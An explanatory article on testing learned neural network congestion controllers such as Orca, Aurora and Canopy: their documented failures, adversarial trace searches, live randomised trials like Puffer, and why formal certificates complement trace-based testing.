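# Why learned network controllers need formal certificates as well as tests on traces

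## What is a learned network controller, and how is one usually tested?

A learned network controller is a neural network that repeatedly reads measurements of a computer network and sets one of its controls, most often the speed at which a computer sends data. For about four decades, engineers hand-wrote the rules for setting these controls. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to set them by trial and error, and they usually test these networks by replaying recorded network conditions and averaging their performance. Some researchers also want a formal certificate, which is a computer-generated proof that the controller meets a precise requirement on every input in a stated range, including inputs that were never tested.

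### Packets, queues and the congestion window

Most of this work concerns congestion control, the task of sending data fast enough to use a network's capacity without flooding it. A computer that sends a file over the Internet splits it into packets, typically of up to 1,500 bytes. The receiver replies with acknowledgements, and the time between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgement is the round-trip time. The slowest link on the path is called the bottleneck. When packets reach it faster than it can send them on, they wait in memory called a buffer, and the time each packet waits there is its queuing delay. A full buffer drops any new packets that arrive, and the sender detects the loss only when the acknowledgement fails to arrive.

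The sender cannot directly observe the capacity of the bottleneck, the size of the buffer or the number of other senders. It can control its congestion window, which is the amount of unacknowledged data it may have in the network at one time.

The right window size follows from the bandwidth-delay product, which is the link's capacity times the minimum round-trip time. For a link of 48 megabits per second (Mbps) with a round trip of 25 milliseconds when the buffer is empty, the product is 1.2 megabits, or 100 packets of 1,500 bytes. A window of 100 packets is just enough to keep this link full, while a window of 50 leaves it idle half the time. A window of 200 doesn't increase throughput, because the extra 100 packets wait in the buffer and add 25 milliseconds to every round trip.

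Hand-written algorithms look for this size in different ways, and *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the signal they act on. Cubic, the default on most platforms, enlarges its window until a packet is lost, then cuts it and starts enlarging it again. Vegas compares expected and actual throughput, and slows down when the gap suggests a growing queue. BBR estimates the bottleneck's capacity and the minimum round-trip time, and sets its sending rate from their product.

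None of them does well everywhere. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, ran such algorithms through a large set of emulated networks and counted a win whenever one came within 10 percent of the best score. Vegas won 39 percent of the scenarios with a single sender, where the score rewarded high throughput and low delay, and Cubic won 17 percent. In scenarios that scored fair sharing with Cubic traffic, Cubic won 67 percent and Vegas 0.6 percent. (Cubic's lead in a contest about getting along with Cubic is no great surprise.)

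### Learning a policy from reward

Researchers train controllers on the guess that the recent history of acknowledgements holds patterns that a fixed rule misses. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) give an example in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. On a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1 percent of packets at random, Cubic treated every loss as a sign of congestion and left capacity unused, while their trained controller kept the link busy. A sender can tell the two kinds of loss apart because random losses come at the same rate however fast it sends, while congestion losses grow with the sending rate.

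The usual training method is reinforcement learning. Time runs in short steps. At each step the controller receives a state, here a list of recent measurements, and outputs an action, here a change to the sending rate or the window. The training program then computes a reward, a single number that typically rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. The function from state to action is the policy. A neural network represents it as layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of values from earlier layers and usually passes it through a fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected value of

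r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count. They need to count for something, because sending too fast does its damage late, once the buffer has filled. Jay and colleagues tried three values: with γ at 0.99 the controller learned quickly, with 0.5 it eventually reached a reasonable policy, and with 0 it learned nothing useful.

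The expected reward is an average over the links that the training program sets up, in which each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A policy can therefore earn a high average reward and still react badly to measurements that training seldom or never produced. In the designs below, the controller's weights stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from such mistakes in use.

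### Aurora, Orca, Sage and Pensieve

Jay and colleagues' Aurora controller replaces the hand-written algorithm entirely. It divides time into short intervals and computes three figures for each: how fast latency is rising or falling, the ratio of current latency to the lowest the connection has had, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its designers preferred ratios to milliseconds because a ratio means much the same thing on a fast link as on a slow one. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, takes the figures from the last several intervals as input and outputs a number *a*. If *a* is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025*a*, so an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 percent. If *a* is negative, the sender divides its rate by 1 − 0.025*a*.

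Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. One more percentage point of loss lowers the reward as much as 20 more milliseconds of latency or two fewer packets per second of throughput. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora entirely in simulation, with a single sender on links of constant capacity between 1.2 and 6 Mbps and latency between 50 and 500 milliseconds. In tests far outside those ranges, it used nearly all the capacity of emulated links from 1 to 128 Mbps, but did poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond, where the handling of real packets added timing noise that the simulator lacked. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift.

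Abbasloo, Yen and Chao (2020), in *Classic Meets Modern*, objected to designs that throw the classic algorithms out, citing their overhead, convergence problems and weak performance on unfamiliar networks. Their own controller, Orca, keeps Cubic running and corrects it. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, a draft whose final version bears the title *Canopy*, set out the mechanism in detail. Cubic does the fine-grained work. At longer, regular intervals a neural network reads six measurements: average throughput, loss rate, average queuing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report, and a smoothed round-trip time. It outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and Orca sets

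window = 2^(2*a*) × Cubic's window.

When *a* is 0, Orca uses the window that Cubic computes. When *a* is 1, the window is four times as large, and when *a* is −1, it is a quarter of the size. If Cubic computes a window of 100 packets, Orca can set it anywhere from 25 to 400.

That is a wide range. On the 48 Mbps link above, a window of 100 packets is exactly right. A window of 25 would leave three quarters of the capacity idle. A window of 400 would put 100 packets on the path and leave 300 for the buffer. If the buffer has room for 200, it drops the other 100, and the 200 that fit add 50 milliseconds to the 25-millisecond round trip. Cubic therefore limits how far wrong the neural network can go in one step, but not enough to make it safe.

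Orca's reward is a version of a measure called power. It is throughput minus a penalty for packet loss, all divided by delay. The training program scales the reward by the highest throughput and lowest delay observed, and ignores small increases in delay so that a very short queue does not lower the reward.

Sage learned from the hand-written algorithms themselves. Yen and colleagues ran 13 algorithms from the Linux kernel in more than 1,000 emulated environments. At each moment they recorded 69 measurements, the ratio of the algorithm's new window to its old one, and the reward that followed, for a total of over 60 million data points. Sage then trained only on these records, without sending any packets, a method called offline reinforcement learning. One of its two rewards resembles Orca's. The other is highest when a sender takes exactly its fair share of a link beside Cubic traffic. Because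 the rewards show which changes turned out well, Sage can in principle do better than the algorithms it learned from. After five days of training, it won more of the single-sender scenarios than any of the 13.

The same approach extends beyond congestion control. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) examined three controllers, one of which, Pensieve, chooses the quality at which a video player downloads the next few seconds of a film. Eliyahu and colleagues also observed that controllers of this family tend to be small, because experts have already reduced their inputs to a few meaningful figures. Image classifiers, which work from raw pixels, are usually far larger. The small size of these controllers makes it feasible to prove properties of them.

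### Use in production

Whether any learned network controller is used outside laboratories depends on how strictly the term is defined. Microsoft uses a close relative in Teams, its video-calling product. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that Microsoft researchers trained by offline reinforcement learning on about a million network traces recorded from calls. Every 60 milliseconds, it reads packet statistics and estimates the available bandwidth. The estimate sets the bitrate of the audio and video encoders, which in turn determines the sending rate.

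Before release, a two-week test compared the learned estimator with the older, rule-based one over more than 25 million calls. Among calls that users rated, the share rated poor fell from 1.80 to 1.60 percent. Measured video quality rose by 0.05 percent, and audio quality hardly changed. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it was measured on live traffic at a scale no laboratory test approaches.

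PCC Vivace is a less clear case. Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild*, report six years of live use at their company, Compira Labs, for video streaming, game downloads and connected cars. Vivace learns while it runs, by making small changes to its sending rate in whichever direction improves its score on a fixed formula for throughput, loss and delay. But it has no trained neural network, and an engineer can read its few constants.

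There is little evidence that neural networks that set the congestion window themselves are widely used. An earlier Meta AI post, *Open sourcing mvfst-rl*, introduced a research platform for congestion control by reinforcement learning and said the company knew of no such system in production. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, still described the field as being in its early days, and in May 2026 Chen and colleagues wrote that wide deployment was yet to come.

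### How a test on traces runs

A researcher can test a new controller in a simulator, on the live Internet or on an emulated link. Mazilu and colleagues explain that simulators make results easy to repeat but are less realistic, while on the live Internet nobody controls, or even knows, what other traffic is present. Most groups choose emulation, in which real software sends real packets through an artificial bottleneck.

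The first step is to choose traces. A trace is a recorded or constructed sequence of network conditions, mainly the link's capacity over time. Yang and colleagues used 22 traces. They built 18 by hand, with sudden and frequent changes in capacity, and took four from real networks, including the mobile networks of AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. Yen and colleagues used 23 recordings from cellular networks in their tests on highly variable links.

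Most of these groups emulate the link with Mahimahi, which holds back real packets so that they leave no faster than the trace allows. The researcher also sets the link's own delay and the size of its buffer, which papers usually state as a multiple of the bandwidth-delay product. Chen and colleagues use what they call the standard setup, a delay of 10 milliseconds and a buffer of twice the product. Yang and colleagues ran some of their tests with a buffer of one times the product and again with five times, because an oversized window causes delay when the buffer is deep and packet loss when it is shallow.

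Then a client requests data from a server running the controller under test, and the server sends without pause until the trace ends. The researcher repeats the run on the same trace with other controllers, called baselines. Yang and colleagues used Orca, Cubic, Vegas and BBR. Because results from real software vary slightly between runs, they ran every controller five times on every trace, or 110 runs for each controller at a given buffer size.

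Three numbers usually come out at the end:

- **Average utilisation** is the share of the link's capacity that the controller used.
- **Average delay** is, in most papers, the mean time that packets spent queuing.
- **95th-percentile delay** is the value that 95 percent of the delay measurements do not exceed. It gives some idea of the bad moments, though the worst 5 percent can be as bad as they like without changing it.

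Test results have to include both utilisation and delay because high utilisation and low delay are each easy to achieve alone. On the 48 Mbps link, a constant window of 25 packets never causes a queue but uses only a quarter of the capacity, while a constant window of 300 packets uses all of it but adds 50 milliseconds of queuing delay. Papers commonly average each measure over all traces of the same kind and plot one against the other. The controller nearest the corner with high throughput and low delay is considered the best.

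### A property and a certificate

Unlike these numbers, a property states how the controller should behave under given conditions. For example, Yang and colleagues propose that the controller should not enlarge its window if queuing delay has stayed above a set multiple of the round-trip time for a given period. This is sensible because a long queue means that the sender already has too much data in the network.

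A utilisation of 90 percent describes only the runs that produced it. The property covers every combination of measurements that fits the description, including combinations that none of the 22 traces produced. A certificate is a proof, generated by a program called a verifier, that the controller satisfies the property for all of them. If the controller enlarges its window for even one such combination, no certificate for that property can exist, however good the controller's averages are. Orca scores well on many traces but sometimes moves its window in the wrong direction.

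The certificate covers only the property. Yang and colleagues pair the rule about long queues with a matching rule that a controller should not shrink its window when queuing delay has stayed near zero. A controller that always kept its window at one packet would satisfy both rules, so a verifier could certify it. But it would use only 1 percent of the 48 Mbps link's capacity, which one run on one trace would reveal.

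## How do learned congestion controllers fail, and do hand-written ones fail less?

Orca's failures are the best documented, partly because its code is public. Yang and colleagues ran it on traces where capacity changed often and found that it could end up sending far too slowly, even without any measurement error and also when the error was small.

### Orca's small windows

The noise experiment used a trace that Orca handled reasonably well and shifted each delay measurement by a random amount of up to 5 percent before the neural network read it. Errors of that size are ordinary and can arise when a receiver holds back an acknowledgement to confirm several packets at once, or when acknowledgements queue on their way back. Just before the 11.4-second mark, the altered measurements still showed a delay close to the minimum, so the link had room. Orca nevertheless kept its window small and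 left much of the link idle, although it had chosen a larger window for a similar input without noise. Each window affects the next measurements, so a small difference at one step can grow over later steps.

On the worst trace, the noise cut utilisation by 18 percent. On some traces it improved Orca's results, because it pushed the controller out of a bad choice by chance. These gains show the same weakness as the losses, which is that the window depends on differences in the input that carry no information about the network.

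On another trace, Orca failed without any added noise. About 17 seconds in, queuing delay was low and Cubic proposed a window of more than 100 packets, but Orca cut it to fewer than 50. The neural network's output *a* must therefore have been below −0.5, when a value near zero would have let Cubic fill the link. The network kept making the same correction, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time. Yang and colleagues also saw the opposite error, in which Orca rapidly enlarged a window that was already too big.

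They blame gaps in the training data, arguing that a poor reward would have corrected Orca's response if its training had included these measurements. That is plausible, though nobody has traced the fault to particular weights. They also built these traces themselves and had a remedy to present: Canopy, a version of Orca trained with feedback from a verifier. Under the same noise, Canopy lost at most 2 percent of its utilisation. Their examples establish that the failures exist, but give little evidence of how often a user would encounter them.

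### Shallow buffers and changing paths

Orca's designers trained it with buffers of twice the bandwidth-delay product. On the 48 Mbps link from the earlier example, such a buffer adds 50 milliseconds of delay when full, which is easy to detect. A buffer of 0.2 times the product holds 20 packets and overflows when the delay has risen by only 5 milliseconds. Orca's reward ignores small increases in delay, so training did little to teach it to slow down that early.

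Giacomoni (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*, reported that Orca can cause up to a thousand times as many retransmissions as Cubic on small buffers. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, Canopy lost 18 percent fewer packets than Orca on the hand-built traces and 30 percent fewer on the real ones. Canopy's utilisation was also slightly higher.

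Mazilu and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of controllers that other groups had designed. They spent 404 hours testing the neural controllers Orca, Sage and Astraea, along with Vivace, Cubic and BBRv3. In one experiment they changed the link every 10 seconds, choosing a random capacity from 1 to 100 Mbps and a random round-trip time from 20 to 200 milliseconds. Cubic made the best use of the capacity, with BBRv3 a little behind. Astraea achieved less than half of the optimum, and Sage came last.

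The neural controllers did badly because they rely on the lowest round-trip time or the highest throughput seen so far, which can become outdated. Suppose the path of the 48 Mbps link lengthens, and its round-trip time with an empty buffer rises from 25 to 200 milliseconds. A controller that still uses 25 milliseconds as the minimum computes a queuing delay of 175 milliseconds, although no packet is waiting. It then cuts its window, even though the longer path needs 800 packets in flight instead of 100. In one run, Orca's sending rate collapsed after such a jump and did not recover when capacity later increased. Cubic responds to loss instead of delay, so a longer path does not make it cut its window.

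According to Mazilu and colleagues, none of the three controllers was trained on changing round-trip times. Such changes are routine on low-orbit satellite networks because the satellites keep moving.

A second experiment kept the round-trip time at 100 milliseconds and dropped up to 5 percent of packets at random. This time the hand-written algorithms performed poorly. Cubic cut its window after each loss, and BBRv3's rate collapsed because the average loss exceeded a 2 percent threshold in its rules. Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better than they had on the changing paths, but Vivace, which contains no neural network, beat all three.

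### Sharing a link

Most early tests of learned controllers used one sender, so they couldn't show how competing senders share a link. Mazilu and colleagues ran two Orca senders on a 100 Mbps link with equal round-trip times and a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product. One sender consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other. Two Cubic senders shared the link far more evenly. Orca's designers had argued that it would be fair because of the form of its reward and because it builds on Cubic.

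When Orca competed with Cubic, the outcome depended on the size of the buffer and on who started first:

- With a buffer of 0.2 times the product, Orca took nearly everything. Against several Cubic senders, it reached close to 100 times their average throughput.
- With a buffer of one times the product, Orca dominated if it started first and shared fairly if it started second.
- With a buffer of four times the product, an Orca sender that started second got almost nothing. Cubic had already filled the buffer, so Orca never observed the path's true minimum delay or its full capacity.

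To address this problem, Astraea's designers added fairness to the reward and trained several senders together. This worked well within the training range. In Mazilu and colleagues' tests, Astraea was also the fairest of the six controllers when two senders had different round-trip times, where Cubic is known to be unfair. But when both senders had round trips longer than the 140 milliseconds used in training, it shared the link less fairly, though it still filled it. Astraea's published results were fairer than these, and Mazilu and colleagues found a likely reason in the published configuration files. The files turned on fair queuing, which makes the bottleneck itself divide capacity among the senders.

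Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, also describe poor fairness on unfamiliar networks as a common fault of learned controllers. In their design, Jury, the neural network receives only changes in loss and in scaled round-trip time, not throughput, and outputs a range of permitted adjustments. A separate step then selects an adjustment from that range based on how much of the bottleneck the sender already occupies.

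*Fair-Aurora* (2026) tested three ways of making Aurora, which had been trained alone, share a link: a fairness term in the reward, extra inputs, and a different penalty for loss. A modest change to the reward worked best. It scored 0.876 on Jain's index, a measure of fairness that equals 1 when all senders get the same throughput, and reduced total throughput by less than 1 percent. Stronger fairness incentives sometimes made sharing worse.

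BBRv3 also shares bandwidth unfairly. With buffers of up to one bandwidth-delay product, it took two to three times as much bandwidth as the average competing Cubic sender.

### Searching for the worst case

These comparisons used conditions that the researchers chose in advance. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) instead searches automatically for conditions that hurt a particular hand-written controller. Its genetic algorithm keeps the most damaging sequences of capacity and latency, recombines and alters them, and tests the results on real Linux code. The search covered 17 algorithms in the Linux kernel, pairing each with every other and looking for conditions in which it did worse than its partner. All 17 had a serious weakness against at least one partner. When the search compared controllers with the available capacity instead of with each other, Cubic fell 46 percent short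 of that capacity, BBR 79 percent and Vegas 85 percent.

One failure resembles Orca's low-window state. In tests of fairness between Cubic and BBR, a sender behaved normally for 40 to 80 seconds, then sent only one packet at a time until the run ended, up to a minute later. BBR's developers acknowledged the problem.

The main evidence that learned controllers are more robust than hand-written ones comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested both with the same kind of search in a framework called CCLab. For each controller, they used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that watched the controller run and set the link's capacity at each step.

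An adversary rewarded simply for lowering the controller's own reward raised delay for some controllers and lowered utilisation for others, which made the results hard to compare. The final version of the adversary's reward rises as utilisation falls, with a penalty whenever queuing delay drops below the controller's usual level. Without that penalty, a controller that merely became cautious, sending less and queuing less, would have counted as successfully attacked.

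When the adversary could pick any capacity from 1 to 96 Mbps, it jumped between the extremes, which would defeat any controller. The researchers therefore limited the average change between steps to 48 Mbps, which still allows large swings. They used random traces under the same limit as the baseline.

Chen and colleagues kept the trace from each adversary that lowered its target's performance most, then ran all six controllers on all six traces. Besides Orca, Canopy, Cubic and Vegas, they tested Illinois, which reacts to both loss and delay, and LP, which is designed for low-priority background transfers. The table gives utilisation in percent.

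| Controller | Random traces | Trace made for this controller | Worst of the six traces | Largest fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 12.1 |
| Canopy | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 18.8 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 18.4 |
| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | 29.6 |

Orca and Canopy kept at least 82 percent utilisation on every trace, and none of the hand-written algorithms did.

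In a separate experiment, the adversary falsified only the minimum round-trip time. When it could shift the value by up to 50 percent either way, utilisation fell by about 8 points for Orca and 3 for Canopy, compared with 15 for BBR and 10 for Vegas. With shifts of up to 5 percent, Orca lost less than one point. Yang and colleagues reported a larger loss of 18 percent, but they disturbed the delay itself, and their figure came from their worst trace, while Chen and colleagues averaged over 14 traces. The small shifts still raised Orca's 95th-percentile delay from 12.5 to 19 milliseconds.

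### How far the CCLab result reaches

Cubic, Illinois and LP had their largest drops on traces made for other controllers. Cubic lost 7.7 points on the trace made for it, less than the 10.1 points Orca lost on the trace made for Orca. The overall result still holds, because a trace that hurts a controller counts whichever controller it was made for. But the adversaries were far from finding the worst case, since the one trained against Cubic missed a trace on which Cubic did 11 points worse. The one trained against Orca may have missed a worse trace too.

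The ranking also mostly leaves out delay. The adversary had to keep queuing delay above a floor, but the headline figures don't measure how far above the floor it went. On all six traces, both Orca and Canopy had longer queuing delays than Cubic. On the trace made for Orca, Cubic had higher utilisation than Orca (95.4 against 85.5 percent) and lower delay (51 against 62 milliseconds). Cubic also beat Orca on both measures on the trace made for Cubic.

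The test conditions suited Orca as well. Chen and colleagues' standard buffer matched the one used in Orca's training, which avoided the shallow buffers where Orca does badly. They also kept the link's delay fixed, which excluded the changing paths where Cubic did best and the neural controllers failed. They expected delay to matter less than capacity and left it for future work, but Ahmed and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CCLab, found that changes in latency were critical for producing damaging conditions. The adversary targeted utilisation, so the tests did not cover fairness either.

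The sample of learned controllers is also narrow. Canopy is Orca's design with a different training reward, and both adjust a window that Cubic computes. Their results may not hold for Aurora, which has no hand-written algorithm beneath it, or for Sage or Astraea. LP's designers intended it to give way at early signs of congestion, so part of its 30-point fall is intended behavior.

On a fixed path with a familiar buffer and rapidly changing capacity, the two learned controllers still used more of the link in their worst runs than the four hand-written ones did. On the trace made for Canopy, Orca's average change in window was about 36 times as large as Cubic's, although Chen and colleagues had first guessed that learned controllers adjust their windows more smoothly. They concluded that large, well-timed changes let Orca follow the capacity up and down. Changes of that size presumably also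 flood shallow buffers.

### Finding and repairing a fault

Hand-written algorithms have a clearer advantage when an engineer has to find and fix the cause of a failure. Ahmed and colleagues traced one of BBR's failures to a bug in the Linux kernel. In the network conditions their search produced, latency stayed high for about a second and then dropped sharply, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The sender mistook a late packet for a lost one and sent it again. After both copies had arrived, the receiver failed to update its acknowledgement number and kept requesting a packet it already had, until BBR stalled and waited for a timeout. The researchers confirmed this sequence with standard network tools. Their search found no such case in a newer kernel.

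Chen and colleagues could explain LP's losses in similar detail. On the trace made for LP, capacity repeatedly rises to a peak and declines. LP adjusts too slowly to each decline, so the queue gets a little longer each time, until the smoothed delay crosses a fixed threshold and LP sharply cuts its window. It then grows the window back in small steps and hits the threshold again before it has caught up. An engineer who wants to change this behaviour therefore knows which threshold to adjust.

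Mazilu and colleagues explain BBRv3's behaviour by its rules, such as the 2 percent loss threshold and a wait of up to three seconds before it looks for new capacity. They also found that Sage becomes more aggressive as more Cubic senders join, but could only conjecture that Sage, having trained with few competitors, had learned to respond to competition this way. They warn that such explanations of a neural controller may be plausible but wrong.

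Engineers can't edit a rule inside a neural network, so they usually repair a learned controller by training it further, which can change its behaviour everywhere. Chen and colleagues continued Orca's training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial traces. When each draw had a 20 percent chance of being an adversarial trace, utilisation on the trace made for Orca rose from 85.49 to 91.66 percent, and delay fell slightly. On Yang and colleagues' hand-built traces, however, queuing delay rose by almost half, from 14 to 21 milliseconds, while utilisation rose by only one percentage point.

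Other mixtures did much worse. With a 10 percent chance, the retrained Orca's utilisation was lower than the original's even on the adversarial trace, at 80.1 percent, and fell from 95.6 to 82.3 percent on random traces. With an 80 percent chance, it kept its gain on the adversarial trace but used only a third of the capacity on random ones. For the successful mixture, Chen and colleagues give two different figures for random traces, 94.65 percent in the main results and 90.82 in an appendix. They also did not report training a new adversary against the retrained controller, which would have shown whether retraining had removed the weakness or replaced it with another.

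Repairs to hand-written algorithms can also go wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found conditions in which Cubic got 12 times the throughput of BBR's first version. When they replaced that version with the third, BBR got 11.6 times the throughput of Cubic. They also found that the third version can take a long time to speed up, and that switching to the queue setting its developers recommend made no difference.

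### What the case for certificates depends on

Neither learned nor hand-written controllers fail less in every setting, and the case for certificates doesn't depend on learned ones being worse. If they were worse everywhere, operators could keep using Cubic and wouldn't need a proof. A certificate is worth the effort when a controller performs well enough that someone wants to use it, but it is hard to tell from its design where it will fail.

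Orca's failures are harder to predict from its design than Cubic's. Anyone who knows that Cubic cuts its window after every loss can predict that random loss will slow it down. Nobody looking at Orca's architecture or average scores would have expected trouble 17 seconds into a particular trace. Hand-written controllers can also fail unexpectedly, as BBR did when its stalls surprised people who could read every line of its code. Researchers have therefore tried to prove properties of hand-written algorithms too, usually on simplified models of the network.

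Certificates would help with only some of the failures described here. Orca's low-window state is a wrong response to correct measurements, and the rule against shrinking the window when queues are short would forbid it. A limit on how far the window may move when the measurements shift by 5 percent would address the sensitivity to noise. But when the path lengthens, the controller cuts its window because the queue looks long, and Yang and colleagues' rule about long queues allows that.

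## What can tests on traces show, and what can they not?

Mazilu and colleagues found the failures on lengthening paths by running the controllers, without having to suspect the cause or write a rule about it beforehand. A verifier checks only the properties that someone has thought to state, so tests can reveal faults that it would miss.

### What a test captures

A test also exercises the whole system. Throughput depends on the neural network, how the operating system spaces out packets, when acknowledgements return, and how the queue at the bottleneck grows and drains. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) point out that a proof about Sage's throughput would have to model all of this mathematically over hundreds of round trips, which they consider intractable in practice. A test on an emulated link runs the real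 software instead of a model. One of BBR's stalls came from a bug in the receiving computer's kernel, which nobody could have found by studying BBR's rules.

Emulation has limited time resolution. *Emulation vs Simulation* (2026), which compares the two methods on satellite links, generated traffic with a standard tool that reports at most once every 100 milliseconds. The paper notes that this interval hides bursts and sudden window changes. On the 48 Mbps link from the earlier example, 100 milliseconds is four round trips, long enough for a sender to overflow a shallow buffer and recover. A simulator can record every variable at the moment it changes.

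### Live randomised trials

The most convincing tests use real traffic and assign controllers at random. The best-documented public example concerns video streaming, not congestion control. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes Puffer, a free Stanford University website that streams live television. For each session, the server randomly picks the algorithm that will choose the picture quality, without telling the viewer which one. Every algorithm therefore serves the same mix of networks and viewers on average, so if the results differ by more than chance can explain, the algorithms are the cause.

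The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and compared five algorithms on 13.1 years of video. The picture quality score measures, in decibels, how closely the compressed picture matches the original.

| Algorithm | How it chooses the quality | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | A neural network predicts download times and a hand-written planner chooses | 0.13% | 16.64 |
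| MPC | The same planner, with a simple average of past throughput | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | A fixed rule based on how much video the player has stored | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | A neural network trained in simulation chooses directly | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC | A more cautious version of MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 |

In earlier tests on traces, MPC and Pensieve had beaten BBA, the simplest of the five. On Puffer, MPC stalled more than BBA, and Pensieve had worse picture quality. Only Fugu consistently beat BBA on both measures. Its viewers also stayed 5 to 9 percent longer on average, entirely because of the few who watched for more than three hours. No emulator could have revealed this effect, which Yan and colleagues could not fully explain.

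Such trials need a lot of data because stalls are rare, occurring in only 4 percent of the streams. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of time stalled extended 13 to 21 percent either side of the estimate. The difference in time stalled between BBA and Pensieve could therefore be due to chance. Earlier papers had reported gains between 3 and 25 percent from traces or from live experiments lasting hours or days. Yan and colleagues calculated that reliably telling apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15 percent takes about two years of video, and their confidence intervals suggest that comparing stalls takes even more.

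A larger service collects data faster, but its results can still be inconclusive. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, reported that a learned controller outperformed Facebook's hand-written ones in a week of live use covering 30 million sessions. But according to Yan and colleagues, any change in stalling in that test was too small to distinguish from chance.

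Yan and colleagues also used Puffer to check training in emulation directly. They trained a second copy of Fugu on emulated links that replayed broadband traces from the US Federal Communications Commission. On live traffic, this copy did far worse than the original and worse than every other algorithm in the trial. The two copies had the same design, so the training data must account for the difference. When the researchers retrained Pensieve on traces from Puffer, it improved but remained significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

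A controller trained in simulation can perform well on real networks, although for a few years these results looked like strong evidence against training that way. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller called Gelato entirely in simulation and tested it on Puffer for a year, in a trial with 58.9 years of video. Gelato stalled 78 percent less than an early version of Fugu and 81 percent less than BBA, and had better picture quality than both.

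Much of the gain came from the choice of training traces. Slow connections are rare in Puffer's recordings, so a random training selection contains few of them. Patel and colleagues grouped similar traces and drew more often from the rare groups. A copy of Gelato trained without this rebalancing already performed well, but the rebalanced one stalled less than half as much. They deployed the best of several trained copies, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. Training in simulation can evidently work, at least with tens of thousands of recordings from the service where the controller will run.

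Live trials also have limits. Puffer's results come from one server in one university data centre, and Yan and colleagues don't know how far the results apply elsewhere. A live trial also needs a service with many users, who experience any failures it uncovers.

### How many traces does a low failure rate require?

Eliyahu and colleagues observe that testing can reveal flaws but cannot prove that there are none. A short calculation shows how much risk of rare failures can remain after tests find none.

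Suppose a researcher defines a failure, such as using less than half of the link, and sees none in *n* independent traces. If the controller's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 22 traces, the number Yang and colleagues used, the upper bound on the failure rate is 12.7 percent, so a controller could pass all 22 and still fail on about one connection in eight. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 299 traces without a failure, and 0.1 percent takes about 2,995. A failure rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 failures in every million connections, or 25,000 in a trial the size of Microsoft's for Teams. A bound of one in a million would take about three million traces without a failure. If the controller fails on one trace, the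 number needed for the 0.1 percent bound rises to about 4,700.

Running 2,995 traces at 30 seconds each takes about 25 hours on one machine. Getting that many traces is harder, because the formula is valid only for independent traces, and repeated runs on the same trace don't count. Treating all 110 of Yang and colleagues' runs as independent would wrongly lower the bound to 2.7 percent.

The traces must also be a random sample of the conditions the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Yang and colleagues' hand-built traces are good for finding faults but not for estimating how often faults occur. Even if their four recordings from real networks were a random sample, the bound from those four alone would be 53 percent.

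Averages can hide a failure that did occur. A controller that uses 95 percent of the link on 21 traces and 10 percent on the last still averages 91 percent. Problems also tend to concentrate in a small part of the traffic. On Puffer, slow connections accounted for 14 percent of viewing time but 83 percent of stalls, so a random sample consists mostly of connections where stalls are unlikely.

Sample size is less of an obstacle for a large operator. Yan and colleagues put YouTube's load at more than 60 million simultaneous streams, compared with about 60 on Puffer. A live trial at YouTube's scale can measure even very low failure rates, but only by letting the failures happen.

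### How much of the input space does a test reach?

Aurora takes 30 inputs, three figures for each of the last ten intervals. If each input could take only two values, there would be 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. With three values each, there would be about 206 trillion.

A test reaches very few of the two-value combinations. If a controller makes a decision every 25 milliseconds, a 30-second run contains 1,200 decisions, and 110 such runs contain 132,000, or one for every 8,000 combinations.

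This count exaggerates the problem, because many combinations cannot occur. For example, Hè and colleagues note that measurements cannot imply both a fully used link and massive packet drops when the link is uncongested. Successive inputs also overlap, since only three of the 30 numbers Aurora receives are new at each step. A neural network often responds similarly to similar inputs, so testing one input gives some information about others like it, but it is hard to know how much. Orca, for example, sometimes chose very different windows after errors of 5 percent in its delay measurements.

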